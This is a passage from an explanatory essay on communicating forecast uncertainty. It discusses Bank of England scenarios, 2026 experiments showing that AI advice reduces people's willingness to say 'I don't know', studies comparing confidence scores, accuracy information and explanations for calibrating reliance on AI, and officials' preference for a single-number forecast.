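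A firm that could not survive the severe scenario needs to know whether its probability is nearer 2% or 20%. Without probabilities, the scenarios have the same weakness that led the whaling commission's scientists to abandon theirs in 1991. They can also be inconsistent. Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions* reports criticism that the Bank did not explain how its April scenarios related to the much larger oil shock effects it had published in August 2025. Even rough probabilities for each scenario would help, though the Bank would then have to defend them.

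### When an AI supplies an answer

AI systems often give fluent answers without stating a probability. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines the effect of such advice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

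In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people with access to it declined 6% of the time. In the second, the shares were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Last experiment | Declined | Right |
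|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 35% | 27% |
| AI, no stakes | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, stakes | 39% | 27% |
| AI, stakes | 7% | 14% |

With these stakes, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. By the figures in the table, people without AI lost about 0.7 cents per question and people with it lost about 6.5 cents. Both groups would have lost nothing if they had always declined to answer. Money made people somewhat more careful, and they consulted the AI less often in the experiments where they could choose whether to use it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer, but found no sign of this.

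The AI also made people more confident. In the one experiment that measured this, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when there were no stakes, although far fewer answers were right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that, and someone whose AI assistant is usually right about films would reasonably follow it here. The experiments show that people did not detect bad advice, which is worrying, but they don't show how often people would give up saying "I don't know" if the AI were usually right or had stated low confidence in its answer.

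### Showing how reliable the AI is

Telling users how often an AI system is right overall doesn't seem to help them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance in a study of 272 people. Participants made better decisions when told how the system had performed on past cases similar to the current one, but not when told its overall accuracy. The improvement was greatest when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who decided better did not report understanding the system better.

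This makes sense, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every case. Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, and a doctor working alone is right on 70% of both. If one case in ten is rare, the system is right 85% of the time overall, and a doctor who knows only that figure should always follow the system. If she knows its accuracy on each kind of case, she can overrule it on the rare ones.

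A stated confidence for each answer also distinguishes between cases, but its effect on users is less clear. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Explanations did not affect their confidence.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with probabilities. In one experiment, 100 people solved visual puzzles, some alone and others with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Those who also saw probabilities for each option corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, while those who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 16.2%. With only 20 people per group, neither error correction (*p* = 0.055) nor accuracy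 differed significantly between the kinds of support, though every group with AI was much more accurate than people working alone.

On questions from a law school admission test, which 80 people answered with AI support, the explanations did best:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
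| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, which was right 60% of the time. Readers can check the steps in an explanation of a logical argument, but a probability doesn't show them where the reasoning fails. That may be why explanations helped here and not with the puzzles.

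However, the comparison puts probabilities at a disadvantage, because Cohen and colleagues picked the questions so that the AI would be wrong on four in ten. If the AI is normally wrong less often than that, even well-calibrated probabilities would be too high for the questions participants saw, and participants would have learned from those inflated confidence scores.

People may also fail to use a good score. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities. They devised this rule after the experiment, so it needs a test on new participants.

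Changing the format of a confidence score can't make it useful if the score barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that place pieces with a human partner's help. Warning the partner whenever a model was more uncertain than usual would have flagged 57% to 68% of wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of correct ones.

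### Officials who want one number

In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of meteorologists that 61 models of a storm's track did not help him. LeClerc quotes him as saying, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Officials at Grand Forks had also wanted a single figure.

Raftery gives two reasons for this preference for a single forecast over a range. A range gives people three numbers to remember instead of one. An official who acts on a single forecast can also blame the forecaster if it turns out wrong, which is harder to do if the forecaster gave a range.

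The first reason is a fair objection to publishing a full distribution, but not to publishing a probability. "A 20% chance of freezing" is also one number, and students with no special training made better decisions with it. A percentile is simpler still for an agency that has agreed how much risk it will accept, because the percentile can be chosen to match that risk. For members of the public, who would act at many different levels of risk, the best-supported format is the probability of a named event, worded to match the decision, with a numerical range for quantities such as temperature. People tend to act too late on small probabilities, so a warning about a severe danger should probably also include the probability at which action is worthwhile, though no experiment described here has tested this directly.

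The second reason is harder to address with a better format. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but a best estimate lets both the forecaster and the official avoid stating that level. The whaling commission got its single number only after its members had openly accepted a 5% risk.
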